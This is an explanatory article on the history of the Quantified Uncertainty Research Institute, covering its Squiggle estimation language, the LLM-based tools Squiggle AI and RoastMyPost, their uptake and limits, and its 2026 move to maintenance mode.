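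Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a range of $20 to $320, which is too wide because two independent quantities are unlikely to be near the same extreme together. Each input's range runs from half its median to twice its median. The product's range extends a factor of about 2.67 (2^√2) either side of its median, not the factor of 4 that multiplying the ends implies. The nonprofit can conclude that a subscription costing less than $30 per person is about 95% likely to pay for itself, provided its two guesses are sound, since Squiggle can't correct a bad guess.

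Squiggle Hub followed in August 2023. QURI also published eight releases of the language that year, from version 0.6.0 to 0.9.0.

One commenter doubted that QURI needed its own language. He thought that Marimo, a notebook tool for Python, could be just as interactive when combined with an existing statistics library, and could handle more complex models. Gooen replied that QURI had considered Python when it started, and that new projects of this kind often fizzle out. Squiggle's interface was designed for estimation, and QURI could easily change it. He conceded that maintaining Squiggle was a lot of work and that an alternative might become good enough to justify switching. The work took time that the team of two could have spent on models or on finding users.

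### Tools that use language models

QURI found that even skilled experts struggled with the programming and often made errors in their models, so it built Squiggle AI, which Gooen (2025) presented in *Introducing Squiggle AI*. The tool sends a user's question to a language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with extensive documentation on Squiggle. The language model drafts the code, and the tool runs it and returns any errors to the model until the code works. Users can also request extra rounds in which the model looks for suspicious results or improves the explanations.

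The tool took a few months of work to build. QURI paid $0.10 to $0.35 for each full run. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team made 168 runs, which would have cost QURI at most $59.

Gooen, the tool's main user, said it cut the time he needed to build a model from 2 or 3 hours to 10 to 30 minutes. About 20 people attended three workshops, and participants strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. But QURI had not measured how good the models were, partly because cost-effectiveness estimates can rarely be checked against a known right answer. Gooen warned that the results were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that repeated runs could give very different answers. He said QURI would have done more testing with more time and money.

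QURI's last major tool was RoastMyPost, released on December 17, 2025. It splits a blog post into chunks and runs separate checks for factual errors, faulty reasoning, spelling, arithmetic, broken links and doubtful forecasts. Gooen (2025) said in *Announcing RoastMyPost* that the tool had a significant rate of false positives, so people should use it to find possible problems and then judge for themselves.

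One early user, who evaluates research, found the tool useful. Another, Aidan Kankyoku, found most of the flags he opened were misunderstandings. For example, it flagged a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, although most of the post was an argument for it. He saw almost nothing he thought needed an edit. Gooen agreed that some checks were wrong and said the fallacy checker was too aggressive. Avoiding another of the errors would have taken several more web searches, which would have raised the cost.

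Gooen expected to spend perhaps a third of the year on RoastMyPost and said that outside funding would make this much easier. QURI stopped developing it six months after the release.

### Abandoned projects and writing

Two older tools, Foretold and Metaforecast, had stopped working well before QURI closed them. LTFF had funded an engineer for Foretold, a forecasting site that went public in October 2019. Metaforecast let people search different sites for predictions on a topic. Sempere also received $10,000 from Scott Alexander's grants programme to continue Metaforecast, according to *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, a collection of passages from Alexander's blog.

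QURI also wrote more than 90 posts on the EA Forum. Many proposed new methods, such as relative value functions, which estimate how much more valuable one thing is than another without putting everything on a single scale. Gooen's three most popular posts there discussed OpenAI's public messaging, large projects based on flimsy theories, and the downsides of small organisations, rather than QURI's methods or tools. Forum votes don't measure influence, but they suggest that part of QURI's audience came for Gooen's commentary.

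### Who used the tools

Leopold Aschenbrenner built the Future Fund's Squiggle model, which compared the cost-effectiveness of the fund's spending. Gooen called it the largest success of QURI's tools. The project ended when FTX collapsed. Gooen later dated the model to 2023, but it was probably from 2022, since the bankruptcy association ABI reported that the fund's team resigned on November 11 of that year.

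By late 2024, no later user of Squiggle had been as ambitious. It had several users at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of their work was private, but the Centre for Effective Altruism published, for example, a model of the cost to an organisation when an employee leaves.

Guesstimate was still used more than Squiggle in 2024, although its use was slowly declining each year. Activity on Squiggle Hub was limited. QURI couldn't properly measure use of the public Squiggle Playground, where people can write models without an account, and organisations often did a batch of modelling and then didn't return to it for months. These are good reasons not to judge the tools by weekly visitors alone, but they also meant that QURI couldn't show donors how many decisions its tools had improved.

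Gooen would have considered the results "a minor success" for an ordinary web application, but would have been unsure whether they were cost-effective given what else the team could have done. He saw Squiggle as research, and in support he pointed out that fewer than two full-time people had produced a usable language with new features and custom visualisations in under two years. He also expected AI to write much of the Squiggle code in future, so he wasn't sure it made sense to train more people to write it.

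The research argument is reasonable for Squiggle AI, which tested whether language models could take over the hardest part of estimation. It is less convincing for the whole programme, because such research is useful when other people build on it, and Gooen offered little evidence that they had. QURI's code is open-source, so others could still build on it.

### Why QURI stayed a nonprofit

Gooen had given reasons in 2024 for not turning QURI into a business, and he added more personal ones in his comments on its closing announcement. He wrote that a company would have looked more promising with a cofounder to handle the business side. He was also much more motivated to help altruistic researchers than to pursue contracts with large companies, and suspected that a commercial focus would have hurt that work. By 2026 he wasn't sure Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially as language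 models became more powerful.

The tools could have been valuable even without a market, because when a grantmaker chooses better projects, most of the benefit goes to the people those projects help rather than to the software's buyer. But a grantmaker that relied on Squiggle could have paid for it, and there is little sign that any did. The charity's return for 2024 lists $4,540 of sales, 5% of its revenue, but not what it sold. QURI also consulted for several organisations in effective altruism, but its income from this isn't public.

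### Maintenance mode

In June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop new work. He had accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind and was starting the following week. He had decided that the job had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI, and he thought he was unlikely to return full-time.

Gooen said he had recently felt constrained by the money available to run AI models. Squiggle AI had been cheap to run, but RoastMyPost was more demanding. QURI had to limit how many facts it checked in each post, and the AI agents it tested, which could plan their own checks, cost substantially more for little improvement. He was also more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon, which would leave less time for better estimation tools to prove useful and make direct work on AI safety more urgent.

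QURI had enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance, until about mid-2030. This covered servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping. The amount isn't public. Gooen expected maintenance costs to fall over time and wasn't worried about keeping the main tools online.

Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it can, but it doesn't plan major changes. It will formally shut down Foretold and Metaforecast. QURI no longer has any full-time employees and isn't hiring, though it is keeping a couple of part-time contractors. Gooen remains president of the board.

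Gooen told the reader who had offered to take over QURI that there wasn't much to take over beyond a simple brand and a niche community that knew its history. He thought a takeover made the most sense if the person wanted to run Guesstimate or Squiggle, but he was hesitant even about that. He wasn't sure that doing other work in the field inside QURI was any better than starting a new organisation. He also put his previously unpublished drafts and notes online, some of them from 2017, two years before he founded QURI.
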